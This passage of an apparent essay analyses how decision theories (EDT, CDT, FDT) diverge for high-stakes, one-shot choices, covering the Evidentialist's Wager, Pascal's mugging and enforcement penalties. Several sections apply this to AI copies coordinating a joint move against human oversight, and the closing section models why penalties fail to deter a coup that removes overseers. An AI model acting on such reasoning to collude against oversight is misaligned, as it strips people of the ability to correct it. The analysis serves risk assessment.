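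The million agreements neither add to the total weight of 11,000 units nor offset any of it. Dividing that total by the number of dealings gives about 0.011 units per dealing, which could make the disagreements look less important. But another million agreements would roughly halve that average and leave the expected loss at 11,000 units. One divergence can offset another only if the theory that did worse in one does better in the other. If EDT led to the better result in the thousand small cases and CDT in the grave one, a designer would have a net reason of 9,000 units to prefer CDT.

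Agreements can still be evidence that divergences are rare. Suppose someone picks a million dealings at random and finds that the theories agree in all of them. If the true rate of divergence were above three in a million, the chance of such a run would be less than 5%, so the run is good evidence that the rate is lower. But three divergences per million dealings, with a loss of 10 million units each, would mean an average loss of 30 units per dealing. Even a very long run of agreements is compatible with a large expected loss, because it provides no information about how large the loss from a divergence would be.

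### Bigger prizes, same advice

High stakes make an existing divergence matter more, but they don't by themselves create one. Newcomb's problem shows why. Let k be the small prize, M the large one and a the predictor's accuracy, and measure the prizes in utility. By Lewis's formula, EDT then recommends one-boxing when

a > 1/2 + k/(2M)

This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. Multiplying both by 1,000 raises them from $1,000 and $1 million to $1 million and $1 billion, but the threshold stays at 0.5005. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by k at either scale. So at both scales, EDT and CDT agree on two-boxing if the predictor is right 50.03% of the time and disagree if she is right 99% of the time. When they disagree, the larger prizes make the disagreement 1,000 times as weighty.

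The same is true of any decision and of all three theories. Each theory ranks acts by adding up probabilities times utilities. If every utility becomes 1,000 times larger, so does every total, and the ranking stays the same.

In *How Much is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher*, Russell (2017) similarly shows that the confidence people need before acting on a belief depends on the loss from acting on it if it is false, divided by the gain from acting on it if it is true. Suppose one of two boxes contains £1 and you may open only one. It is rational to choose box A if the chance that it holds the money is at least 1/2, and the same is true if the prize is £1,000. Russell admits that it sounds odd to say that no more is at stake with £1,000 than with £1. The oddity goes away if one distinguishes the size of the prize from the confidence needed to act.

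Changing only some of the payoffs, by contrast, changes the ratio between them. In the bank example, suppose a short wait costs nothing, a long wait costs 1 and a wasted trip on Saturday costs 2. Coming back on Saturday is then worthwhile if the bank is at least 50% likely to be open. If a bounced cheque raises the cost of the wasted trip to 100, the couple need to be at least 99% confident that the bank will be open.

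Changing one prize but not the other can likewise create or remove a disagreement over Newcomb's problem. If the large prize rises to $1 billion while the small one stays at $1,000, the threshold falls to 0.5000005, so EDT and CDT now disagree about the predictor who is right 50.03% of the time. If instead the small prize rises to $900,000 while the large one stays at $1,000,000, the threshold rises to 0.95. EDT then recommends two-boxing against a predictor who is right 90% of the time, so it no longer disagrees with CDT about that case.

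The scaling result is about utility, which needn't rise in proportion to money. Lewis noted in passing that r, the ratio of the small prize's value to the large one's, might be somewhat higher if each extra dollar is worth less than the last. Suppose someone values $1 billion only twice as much as $1 million, and would get almost nothing from an extra million on top of a billion. If the value of $1 billion is 1 and the predictor is right with probability a, then with the larger prizes one-boxing is worth a and two-boxing is worth a/2 + (1 − a). EDT then recommends one-boxing only if a exceeds 2/3. With a predictor who is right 60% of the time, EDT and CDT could disagree about the original prizes, provided $1,000 is worth little to this person compared with $1,000,000, but raising the prizes would remove the disagreement.

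Anyone who expects the theories to disagree about a high-stakes choice therefore needs a reason other than the stakes. That reason could be the ratio of what an agent risks to what it could gain, or how closely other agents' choices match its own.

### When one case outweighs the rest

In the ledger, one possible case accounts for most of the weight. Whether real disagreements follow the same pattern depends on how quickly their frequency falls as their stakes rise.

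Mathematicians call losses heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than exponentially as the size increases. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers own a billion dollars between them, one probably owns nearly all of it. Height is not, and two strangers whose heights add up to four metres are probably both about two metres tall. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) illustrates this with two independent quantities from a family of distributions whose tails can be heavy or light. When their sum is very large, the difference between them is nearly as large as the sum if the tails are heavy, and negligible by comparison if they are light.

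Statisticians call this the principle of a single big jump, and it also applies to longer lists of losses. *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (2009) adds that, once the total exceeds a very high level, the largest loss is almost independent of the smallest ones, so knowing the small losses is practically no help in estimating its size.

The principle describes totals already known to be exceptionally large. In an expected total, like the one in the ledger, the weight of rare, high-stakes divergences depends on whether the number of divergences falls faster than the loss from each one rises. The table below compares two patterns in which the largest loss from a single divergence is the same. With each tenfold rise in loss, divergences become 5 times rarer in one pattern and 20 times rarer in the other.

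| Cost of each divergence | Number, if 5 times rarer at each step | Weight | Number, if 20 times rarer at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 625 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 10 | 125 | 1,250 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Total | 781 | 19,375 | 168,421 | 310,000 |

The highest-stakes case accounts for 52% of the total weight in the first pattern but only 3% in the second. Both patterns would be heavy-tailed if they continued indefinitely, so a heavy tail allows one case to dominate an expected total but doesn't guarantee it.

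It is unclear which pattern fits AI systems better. Irreversible losses would add weight to the high-stakes end of the scale, but AI systems may often bargain with their own copies, which would add weight to the low-stakes end. If the system in the ledger faced 100,000 small divergences instead of 1,000, they would together have ten times the weight of the grave case. Decision theory would then matter a great deal, mainly because of how often the theories disagree.

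When copies of an AI system make the same mistake, their many small losses can also amount to one large one. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* considers independent quantities, but losses in finance and insurance, for instance, often occur together. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how much dependence is possible before the single-big-jump principle fails. It fails if two losses are always equal, since each is then half of the total. If a thousand copies make the same mistake on the same day and each loses 10,000 units, they lose 10 million in total, although no single loss is exceptional. The expected total is the same as if the losses were unrelated, but people could face the whole loss at once.

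### Invented catastrophes

If a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster can outweigh a thousand certain losses, it seems that a far smaller chance of a far greater disaster could outweigh anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* retells Nick Bostrom's version, in which a mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, while the money in the wallet is worth one happy day, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

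Someone could use the same trick against any decision theory. They might claim a one in a trillion chance that a system following EDT will one day cause a loss of 10²⁰ units. That possibility would have a weight of 100 million, or 10,000 times that of the grave case in the ledger. An opponent could then invent an equally large disaster for systems following CDT.

The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the "naming game" in a 2025 post on the blog Reflective Altruism. *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises arguments for giving priority to the very long-term future, and compares them to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Critics of the wager reply that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's example is a future in which a tyrant called Carol torments every creature for ages. Thorstad thinks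 people should answer such a story by arguing that it is implausible, rather than by inventing a kind ruler to cancel Carol out. There are countless competing, detailed stories about the future, and they can't all be true, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. Anyone who gives one of them a substantial probability therefore needs to argue for it.

Thorstad was responding in part to Chappell's *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025), which argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, unless an opposite possibility cancels it out. It is therefore a mistake to pick the most likely account of the future and calculate as if it were certain. In the ledger, even if a critic is 99.9% sure that the grave divergence will never happen, it still has a weight of 10,000.

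Thorstad and Chappell are closer than they sound. Chappell also dismisses Pascal's muggers, because their claims aren't credible. The two still disagree about who has to provide the argument. In a comment on Thorstad's post, Chappell objects that sceptics can't treat their own starting probabilities as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. That seems fair. In the ledger, it means that those who worry about the grave case need reasons to put its probability above 1 in 10,000, and those who dismiss it need reasons to put it below.

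Some philosophers would round very small probabilities down to zero. This would block the mugger's argument but make no difference to the ledger, because the thresholds Thorstad lists, from the Marquis de Condorcet's 1 in 100,000 to Bradley Monton's 5 in 10 quadrillion, are all well below 1 in 10,000. Rounding down is also controversial. Hájek and Jackson report an argument that people who do it will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends a middle position on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but not the most sweeping versions of either view.

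A more practical worry is that people are bad at estimating small probabilities. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), Russell continues Bostrom's story with a friend who points out that Pascal's estimates may be wrong. If an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the errors don't cancel out, because the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the middle value. In one of Russell's examples, where errors of several orders of magnitude are common, Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. The correction can also be upward, since a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low. In the ledger, correcting a tenfold overestimate would be enough to bring the grave case down to the break-even point.

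The probability of a grave divergence is also the product of several other probabilities. For a joint move against oversight, many similar systems would need the opportunity to act together, the theories would have to disagree about whether to take part, and the systems would have to do what their theory recommends. If each of these has a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before it, the product is 1 in 1,000. A fourth requirement with the same chance would lower it to the break-even point, and a fifth would leave the grave case with a tenth of the weight of the thousand small ones. Thorstad makes the same point about the long-term future, where each doubtful assumption can reduce even an enormous expected value by orders of magnitude. But these requirements, unlike the mugger's magic powers, can be investigated, since researchers can work out what each theory recommends and test how AI systems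 choose.

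## Using stakes to choose between the theories

The ledger in the previous section was for an outsider, such as a designer, who has a settled view of what would follow from each theory's advice. Choosing is harder for an agent that is unsure which theory is right, because the theories differ on how much is at stake as well as on what to do. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, two-boxing is $1,000 better under CDT, while one-boxing is $979,000 better under EDT. Some philosophers think this imbalance is a reason to take one box, even for someone who thinks CDT is probably right. They favour hedging between theories by weighing each theory's verdict by one's confidence in the theory and by how much is at stake under it.

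### Changing the amounts

Nozick, who first published Newcomb's problem, was at first a lukewarm two-boxer. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that by the 1990s he thought both arguments deserved some weight, because people's choices shift with the amounts. Even resolute two-boxers take one box if the sure $1,000 falls to $1, and all but the most diehard one-boxers take both if it rises to $900,000. With a 99% reliable predictor, neither change affects what the theories recommend. Two-boxing is always better under CDT by the sure sum, and one-boxing is better under EDT until the sure sum reaches $980,000. Nozick concluded that nobody is completely confident in either argument.

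Reason's *Evolution in Action*, a review of Nozick's 1993 book, describes the result as a little of the one-box prescription mixed with a dollop of the two-box one. Nozick's weights stood for how much force each theory really has, so both theories could be partly right. Someone who hedges in the sense used here thinks that one theory is right and doesn't know which. The arithmetic is the same either way. Let p be the agent's confidence in EDT, 1 − p its confidence in CDT, and k the sure sum in dollars. With a 99% reliable predictor, hedging favours one box when

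p × (980,000 − k) > (1 − p) × k

which simplifies to p > k/980,000.

| Sure sum | Confidence in EDT needed to take one box |
|---|---|
| $1 | 0.0001% |
| $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $900,000 | 92% |

Someone who gives EDT a 20% chance of being right should therefore take one box in the first two cases and both boxes in the third. The middle row is a problem for the idea that people already hedge this way. Someone who takes both boxes for an extra $1,000 but only one box when the extra is $1 would have to give EDT a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand, which is oddly low for a question that has divided experts for decades.

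The switches also have more ordinary explanations. EDT itself recommends taking both boxes when the clear box holds $900,000 and the predictor is right only 90% of the time. Someone who usually takes both boxes but leaves $1 behind may not care about a dollar.

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, worked out what follows if decision theory should take this kind of uncertainty into account, and offered a starker pair of cases. In the first, a transparent box holds a stick of gum. An opaque box holds a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds another million plus a stick of gum if the predictor foresaw that you would take only the opaque box. The predictor in the second case must be practically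 infallible, because with even a one in a million chance of error, taking only the opaque box would save two fewer lives in expectation than taking both, and EDT would recommend taking both.

| Case | Advantage of one box under EDT | Advantage of both boxes under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Gum in the transparent box | a million lives, less some gum | a stick of gum |
| A million doses in the transparent box | a stick of gum | a million lives |

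EDT recommends one box in both cases and CDT recommends two in both. Yet it seems right to take one box in the first case and two in the second. Hedging between the theories recommends this for anyone with a reasonable amount of confidence in each.

MacAskill also used hedging to explain why people's intuitions seem to favour CDT in some problems and EDT in others. In the smoking lesion, with the numbers used earlier, refraining is 5 points better under EDT and smoking is 1 point better under CDT, so someone whose confidence in EDT is below one in six should smoke. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he doesn't want to die. If Paul now thinks he is probably not a psychopath, pressing may have a modest advantage under CDT, but under EDT it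 counts as strong evidence that he will die. Someone who mostly trusts CDT can therefore smoke but still not press the button. In 2016 MacAskill took such results to favour the causal approach. In 2021 he and four co-authors used hedging to argue that people should usually act as EDT recommends.

### Ten doses and a thousand agents

The argument comes from *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021). Its main example, Moral Newcomb, replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of medicine. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only B, and none if she expected the agent to take both.

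Suppose first that the predictor is almost perfect. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking B alone, whatever B contains, so one life is at stake. Under EDT, taking B alone is strong evidence that ten people will live, and taking both is strong evidence that only one will, so nine lives are at stake. If p is the agent's confidence in EDT, hedging favours one-boxing when 9p > 1 − p, which means when p is above 10%.

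The Wager adds other agents to this calculation. It runs as follows:

1. An agent that is unsure whether EDT or CDT is right should hedge between them.
2. The two theories share a scale of value, so the agent can compare what is at stake under each.
3. Many other agents' choices correlate with this agent's, which raises the stakes under EDT and leaves them unchanged under CDT.
4. So an altruistic agent should usually act as EDT recommends, even if it thinks CDT is much more likely to be right.

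The stakes under EDT grow if 999 other agents face the same boxes elsewhere and will mirror the agent's choice. One-boxing is then evidence that 10,000 people will live instead of 1,000, so 9,000 lives are at stake. Under CDT the stake is still one life, because the agent's choice doesn't affect what the others do. Hedging then favours one-boxing if the agent's confidence in EDT is above 1/9,001, or about 0.011%, so someone who is 99.9% sure of CDT should still take one box.

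The correlation between agents can be far from perfect. MacAskill and colleagues consider an agent with only 1% confidence in EDT and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which puts 8.8 lives at stake under EDT. Weighted by the agent's confidence, the stakes are 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives under EDT and 0.99 under CDT. The stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times as high for the two to be equal. The agent itself accounts for 1 of the 11.25, so other agents have to supply the remaining 10.25. If the agent's one-boxing raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by one percentage point, 1,025 of them are enough.

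For a human, most of these agents would have to be strangers in the distant future or on other planets. MacAskill and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ human lives in the future, and they think some of those people will probably approach such problems as we do. An AI system has less need of such speculation because thousands of copies of it may be running at the same time, though those copies may not face the same kind of problem.

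MacAskill and colleagues extend the argument to an agent unsure whether CDT or FDT is right, because FDT also takes account of some agents that the choice doesn't affect causally. The extension works well for copies but is less clear for distant strangers, since a correlation of one percentage point may involve neither a shared procedure nor a prediction.

Some evidence suggests that people already respond to the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues report a study they ran with others, in which people were more likely to one-box in Newcomb's problem when more was at stake under EDT than under CDT. Hedging would produce this pattern, but so would following EDT with private doubts about the predictor. The finding also doesn't show whether people ought to hedge, because it only describes how they choose.

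### Whether rationality includes hedging

One can reject the first premise and hold that a rational agent does what the true decision theory recommends, with no further rule for agents who don't know which theory is true. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls this position "hard externalism" and leaves it open as a serious option.

MacAskill and colleagues use extreme versions of Newcomb's problem to argue against the view that only the true decision theory counts. Suppose the transparent box is empty. The two choices are then equally good under CDT, while one-boxing is $980,000 better under EDT. Someone with 90% confidence in CDT and 10% in EDT surely ought to one-box, since doing so is no worse if CDT is true and better if EDT is. But if CDT is true and only the true theory counts, two-boxing is equally rational. When the transparent box instead holds $980,000,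 the choices are equally good under EDT but two-boxing is better under CDT, so even someone who is 90% confident in EDT should take both boxes.

They also imagine that a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000, which proves beyond doubt which decision theory is right and applies it to Moral Newcomb. Reading it costs $5, and refusing to pay seems reckless when lives are at stake. Yet if only the true theory counts, buying the book is a mistake, because the best plan is to keep the $5 and immediately take one box if EDT is true, or both if CDT is true.

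These examples make hard externalism harder to accept, but they don't support the Wager. An agent could follow the theory it finds most likely and use the other only to break ties. That rule handles both extreme versions of Newcomb's problem without weighing one theory's stakes against the other's. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the ties and the book show only that some sense of "ought" depends on the agent's uncertainty. They support hedging itself mainly with intuitions about cases like the gum and the million lives.

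MacAskill and colleagues also admit to two unsolved problems. One is that an agent that hedges needs a rule for doing so, and it may be unsure which rule is right. Under one candidate, My Favourite Theory, the agent follows whichever theory it finds most likely and does not hedge. To choose between the rules, the agent would need a higher rule, which it could also be unsure about, and so on without end. They call this "a major challenge" and assume that someone can solve it.

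The other problem concerns the word "ought". Someone unsure about ethics can say that the true moral theory determines what they morally ought to do, and that hedging is what they rationally ought to do. Someone unsure between EDT and CDT can't draw this distinction, because both are already theories of what one rationally ought to do. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that it is an open question whether anyone ought to hedge, and they defend the rest of the Wager on the assumption that people should. Many summaries of the argument omit this assumption, which makes them less accurate.

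### Comparing lives under two theories

Hedging between moral theories is difficult because they may have no common unit for measuring stakes. Suppose that pushing one person off a footbridge would save five others. One theory recommends pushing because it saves more lives, while another forbids using anyone in this way. Neither theory provides a way to weigh a net gain of four lives against one violated prohibition.

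EDT and CDT are easier to compare because they differ over probabilities, not over how good the outcomes are. A life saved is worth the same under both. MacAskill and colleagues think this holds even for someone who derives an agent's values from its preferences instead of taking them from a moral theory. To give both theories the same values, they use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that covers EDT and CDT in one framework.

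Critics might object that this unfairly favors one theory. Compare total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of welfare, with average utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest average. If the two count a unit of welfare equally in a world with one person, then in a world of n people, giving everyone an extra unit counts n times as much on the total view as on the average view. The total view would then prevail in almost every conflict, which seems to be an arbitrary result of equating the two in a one-person world.

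MacAskill and colleagues reply that the common scale doesn't always favour EDT, using an example called Evil Twin. A transparent box holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and an opaque box holds $20,000 for it if a 99% reliable predictor foresaw one-boxing. The agent's evil twin faces the same choice for half the money and always chooses alike, but donates to an anti-charity that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Two-boxing is $10,000 better under CDT, with or without the twin. One-boxing is $9,600 better under EDT without the twin, but only $4,800 better with him, because the agent's one-boxing is also evidence that the twin will have more to donate to the anti-charity. The scale itself is therefore fair, and which theory it favours depends on which other agents exist.

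That makes the third premise harder to defend than it first seems. Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what this agent does. If they outnumbered the agents who tend to choose as it does, EDT would recommend two-boxing in Moral Newcomb. MacAskill and colleagues consider this unlikely, since an agent would need some special reason to think itself so unusual. They add that an exact balance between the two groups would be a striking coincidence, so the stakes under EDT would be high whichever option it recommended.

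The remark about coincidence doesn't help an agent that can't tell which group is larger, because EDT uses the agent's own probabilities. If the agent thinks either group is equally likely to be the larger, and by the same margin, its choice gives it no evidence on balance about how many people others will save, however uneven the true numbers are. The case for the third premise therefore depends on the argument that agents who choose alike are more common. Wilkinson (2022) makes the same argument in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, reasoning from the people one has met to the agents one hasn't. The argument seems sound, though limited, and it is much stronger for an AI system whose correlated agents are mostly its own copies.

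DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts the related idea that agents should compromise with the values of distant strangers who make decisions in a similar way. In DiGiovanni's model, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, agents have less to gain from compromising with strangers. This would not undermine Moral Newcomb, which needs only correlated agents who also want to save lives.

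### Small credences and infinite worlds

As the number of mirrored choices grows, the confidence in EDT needed to justify one-boxing shrinks towards zero. With a million agents, it is about 0.00001%. The Wager then starts to resemble Pascal's mugging, with an unlikely theory in place of an unlikely promise.

Baker raises this objection against hedging between moral theories. Suppose someone is 99.999% confident in a moderate theory, on which one act scores 10 and another scores 5. On a fanatical theory, which they think has a 0.001% chance of being right, the first act scores 5 and the second scores 1,000,000. The expected scores are about 10 and 15, so hedging favours the second act, even though the person is almost certain it is wrong.

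One possible repair is to compress large scores so that none can exceed, say, 100. This blocks the fanatical theory but hides real differences. If 100,000 points are at stake on one theory and 10,000 on another, both shrink to about 100, and someone who is 51% confident in the second will follow it. In Moral Newcomb, the same limit would make 9,000 lives count for no more than 100. Baker adds that an agent can also be unsure whether to compress scores. If it hedges over that question too, the enormous uncompressed stakes return. Baker cites the Wager as an example.

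The other repair rescales the theories so that any two in which the agent has equal confidence have equal influence. Baker objects that this removes sensitivity to stakes. In a choice between two acts, the rescaling amounts to following the more likely theory, so the gum would count for as much as the million lives, and hedging would no longer fit the intuitions used to support it.

Baker's objection is serious, but its force depends on the agent's confidence in EDT. Well-informed decision theorists disagree, so giving EDT a 5% chance of being right is hardly fanatical. At that level of confidence, hedging favours one-boxing in Moral Newcomb once just two others mirror the agent's choice. Someone whose confidence is 0.011% has better reason to distrust the calculation, and also to question their near-certainty that EDT is wrong.

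According to several leading cosmological theories, the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of every agent. These copies would save infinitely many people whether they all one-boxed or all two-boxed. In ordinary arithmetic the two infinities are equal, so EDT would be indifferent between the options and the Wager would fail.

MacAskill and colleagues restore the difference with a principle from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Under this principle, one act is better than another if it has higher expected value within every region around the agent beyond a certain size. One-boxing passes this test if agents who choose alike outnumber the others in all sufficiently large regions. The stakes under EDT then grow without limit as the regions expand, while those under CDT stay at one life. The principle therefore saves the Wager but also makes it as fanatical as possible,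 because any confidence in EDT above zero is enough to favor one-boxing.

Another problem with the remedy is that it makes the value of a world depend on where people are. Moving the people saved by opposite-minded agents closer to the agent, without changing anyone's welfare, can change the verdict from one-boxing to two-boxing. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, on which two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people with the same welfare. MacAskill and colleagues report a result by the philosopher Amanda Askell that anyone who keeps this principle, along with some other plausible assumptions, must accept that many infinite worlds can't be ranked. They therefore claim only that people who want to avoid having many worlds they can't rank will probably hold a view that supports the Wager.

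Wilkinson argues that followers of EDT can't resist by being cautious about moral choices and preferring the one dose they are sure of. Suppose they can either save one person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. A cautious agent would choose the certain rescue. But if a vast number of correlated agents choose alike, the gambles save an average of slightly more than one life each, so gambling almost certainly saves more people in total. Some very cautious attitudes survive this argument if the number of agents is finite, but Wilkinson argues that none do if it is infinite.

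This doesn't rule out caution about the Wager itself. Gambles average out when each agent's luck is independent of the others'. But whether EDT is correct is the same for every agent, so if it is false, all thousand agents in the example have given up a dose for nothing. An agent that is averse to trading guaranteed benefits for a small chance of being right about decision theory can therefore remain so however large the world is.

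### Agents that care only about their own task

The Wager assumes that the agent values good outcomes wherever they occur. Wilkinson distinguishes moral choices, in which distant effects count as much as nearby ones, from prudential choices, in which people may ignore distant effects. An AI system that cares only about its own patients gives no weight to the doses that 999 copies obtain for theirs. The stakes under EDT then fall from 9,000 lives back to 9, and the confidence in EDT needed for one-boxing rises from 0.011% back to 10%.

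The imbalance disappears in other cases, such as the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy with the payoffs from the Kimi experiment. For an agent that values only its own points, cooperating is one point better under EDT and defecting is one point better under CDT, so hedging means following whichever theory the agent thinks more likely. If the agent also values its copy's points, CDT recommends cooperating too, so the theories agree. Concern for others therefore strengthens the Wager in some cases and makes it unnecessary in others. In Moral Newcomb the disagreement remains because it depends on a predictor, not on a conflict between the agents' goals.

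"Altruistic" is a slightly misleading word for what the argument requires. An agent that wanted as many paper clips as possible, anywhere in the universe, could make the same argument about paper clips instead of lives. The Wager is about how an agent should pursue its values when it is unsure about decision theory, whether or not those values are good for anyone else. If the boxes held something harmful that the agents wanted, a thousand agents persuaded by the Wager would end up with ten times as much of it.

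Training a system to favour CDT may therefore fail to keep its copies from acting together. A system that was 95% confident in CDT, hedged between the theories, and cared about results everywhere could still follow EDT whenever enough copies mirrored its choice, possibly even when that choice concerned human oversight. The designer would also need to know what the system values and whether it hedges.

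## One-shot, unenforceable and irreversible choices

The gravest choices often come only once, with nobody to enforce a promise and no way to undo the result. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give nuclear war as an example of a game that is not repeated. These three features tend to occur together, but they have different effects. A follower of CDT loses one reason to cooperate when there are no future rounds, and another when there are no penalties for breaking an agreement. Irreversibility makes mistakes more harmful because nobody can correct them, but it doesn't create new disagreements between the theories.

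Decision theories can agree even when a choice is one-shot, unenforceable and irreversible. In a one-shot, unenforceable prisoner's dilemma between strangers who reason independently, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend defecting. They disagree only if another agent mirrors or predicts the choice.

### When one round outweighs the future

A traveller who rents a car in a city she will never visit again makes a one-shot choice about how carefully to drive it. But the rental company can keep her deposit, and a garage can repair a dent. The deposit gives her a reason to take care under all three theories, so they agree even without future dealings.

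Without a deposit or a contract, agreement may depend on the future, and a single large round can outweigh it. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 points a round, mutual defection 1, lone defection 5 and lone cooperation 0. The partner cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever, and the discount factor is 0.9. One day the payoffs are unexpectedly k times their usual size, and every later round will be normal. If the partner is sure to cooperate today, a causal reasoner compares:

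- cooperating: 3k + 0.9 × 30 = 3k + 27
- defecting: 5k + 0.9 × 10 = 5k + 9

Defecting gains 2k points today and loses 18 later, so CDT recommends cooperating only while k is at most 9. The limit is lower if the partner might defect. It is about 8.5 if the partner has a 90% chance of cooperating.

If the partner is instead a copy that will make the same choice, then under EDT and FDT cooperating is still worth 3k + 27, but defecting is worth only k + 9, because the copy defects too. Cooperating is better by 2k + 18 points, whatever the size of the round.

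| Size of the round (k) | Advantage of cooperating under CDT | Advantage of cooperating under EDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 20 |
| 9 | 0 | 36 |
| 10 | −2 | 38 |
| 100 | −182 | 218 |

Copies cooperate whichever theory they follow when k is below 9, but when k is 10, two copies that follow CDT both defect, and each ends up 38 points worse off than if both had followed EDT or FDT. This is the strongest case for a link between high stakes and disagreement among the theories, because the size of the round creates the disagreement.

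This is consistent with the earlier result that multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves each theory's advice unchanged, because here only today's payoffs grow. If every later round grew as well, a causal reasoner would compare 30k points for cooperating with 14k for defecting, and would cooperate whatever the value of k. The causal reasoner defects only when today's round is large enough relative to the later ones. Once k is well above 9, the later rounds hardly matter and the choice is almost an isolated one. Raising k further then doesn't change the advice and only increases the points at stake in the disagreement.

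The limit also depends on patience. With these payoffs it is δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so it is 1 if δ is 0.5 and 99 if δ is 0.99. An agent that expects long and valuable dealings can have a causal reason to cooperate even in a very large round. But if both players foresee the large round and expect it to end their cooperation, it works like a known last round, and a causal reasoner may start defecting before it arrives.

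The copy needn't be perfect for EDT to recommend cooperating. Suppose it matches the agent's choice with probability m, and that any defection ends cooperation for good. EDT then recommends cooperating when

m > 5k/(7k + 18)

EDT recommends cooperating at every k if m is at least 5/7, or about 71%. If m is 70%, it recommends cooperating only while k is below 126. In that case, CDT and EDT agree on cooperating in small rounds, disagree in larger ones, and agree on defecting when k is above 126. Raising the stakes can therefore create a disagreement between CDT and EDT and then remove it. FDT may still recommend cooperating in the largest rounds if the mismatches come from randomness in a shared procedure.

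Two agents' decisions may match less closely when a lot is at stake. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that two agents can use the same decision theory and still model a bargain differently. Each may also gain by making its decision depend less on the other's. This objection is weaker for exact copies given the same information than for separately trained systems.

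Economists have studied the enlarged round as a problem for cartels. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, consider firms that keep prices high by threatening a permanent price war. With N firms, one that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole market for one period and gains an extra N − 1 times its usual profit. This gain depends on current demand, while the punishment depends on average future demand, so a large enough boom makes cheating worthwhile. If δ is 0.9 and booms are rare, two firms can keep prices high until a boom multiplies profits by more than 9, the same limit as in the dilemma. Four firms can do so only until a boom multiplies profits by more than 3.

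The cartel in this model needn't collapse, however, because the firms can lower their price during the boom until cheating is no longer profitable and still keep some of the benefit of colluding. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this in the cement industry, where prices tended to fall in booms and rise in recessions. They also found that price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s happened when demand was high.

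Partners in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes protect cooperation similarly, by dividing a large deal into instalments. With a discount factor of 0.9, a round 20 times the usual size would lead a causal reasoner to defect, but four successive rounds at 5 times the usual size would not. Neither remedy is available when the choice is all or nothing.

### How large a penalty must be

The cartel's agreement is unenforceable but neither one-shot nor irreversible. No court will make a firm keep a promise to fix prices, but the firms meet again every month, and a firm that has cut its price can raise it again. In ordinary times the threat of a price war is enough to keep firms from cutting prices, so all three theories can recommend keeping the promise.

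When there are no future rounds, a penalty has to do all the work. Consider a single round of size k, after which defectors pay a penalty F with probability p. Defecting gains 2k points if the other player cooperates and k points if the other defects. A causal reasoner therefore cooperates whatever it expects of the other player if

p × F ≥ 2k

In a normal round with certain punishment, a penalty of 2 points is enough to deter defection. In a round 1,000 times as large, where the courts catch only one defector in ten, the penalty must be 20,000 points. The required penalty grows in proportion to the stakes, but courts can't take more from a defector than the defector has to lose. An agreement that courts can easily enforce at low stakes may therefore become unenforceable at high stakes.

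Penalties are weaker still if the prize puts the winner beyond punishment. Suppose a coup would be worth G to a plotter and has probability s of succeeding. The plotter pays a penalty F only if the coup fails, because after a success the plotters will control the courts. If staying loyal is worth nothing either way, the threat deters a causal reasoner only when

(1 − s) × F ≥ s × G

If the coup has a 50% chance of success, the penalty must be at least as large as the prize. It must be at least 9 times as large if the chance is 90%, and at least 99 times if the chance is 99%. If success is certain, no penalty is large enough, since nobody will impose it. A joint move against oversight could have the same structure, because its success would remove people's ability to respond.

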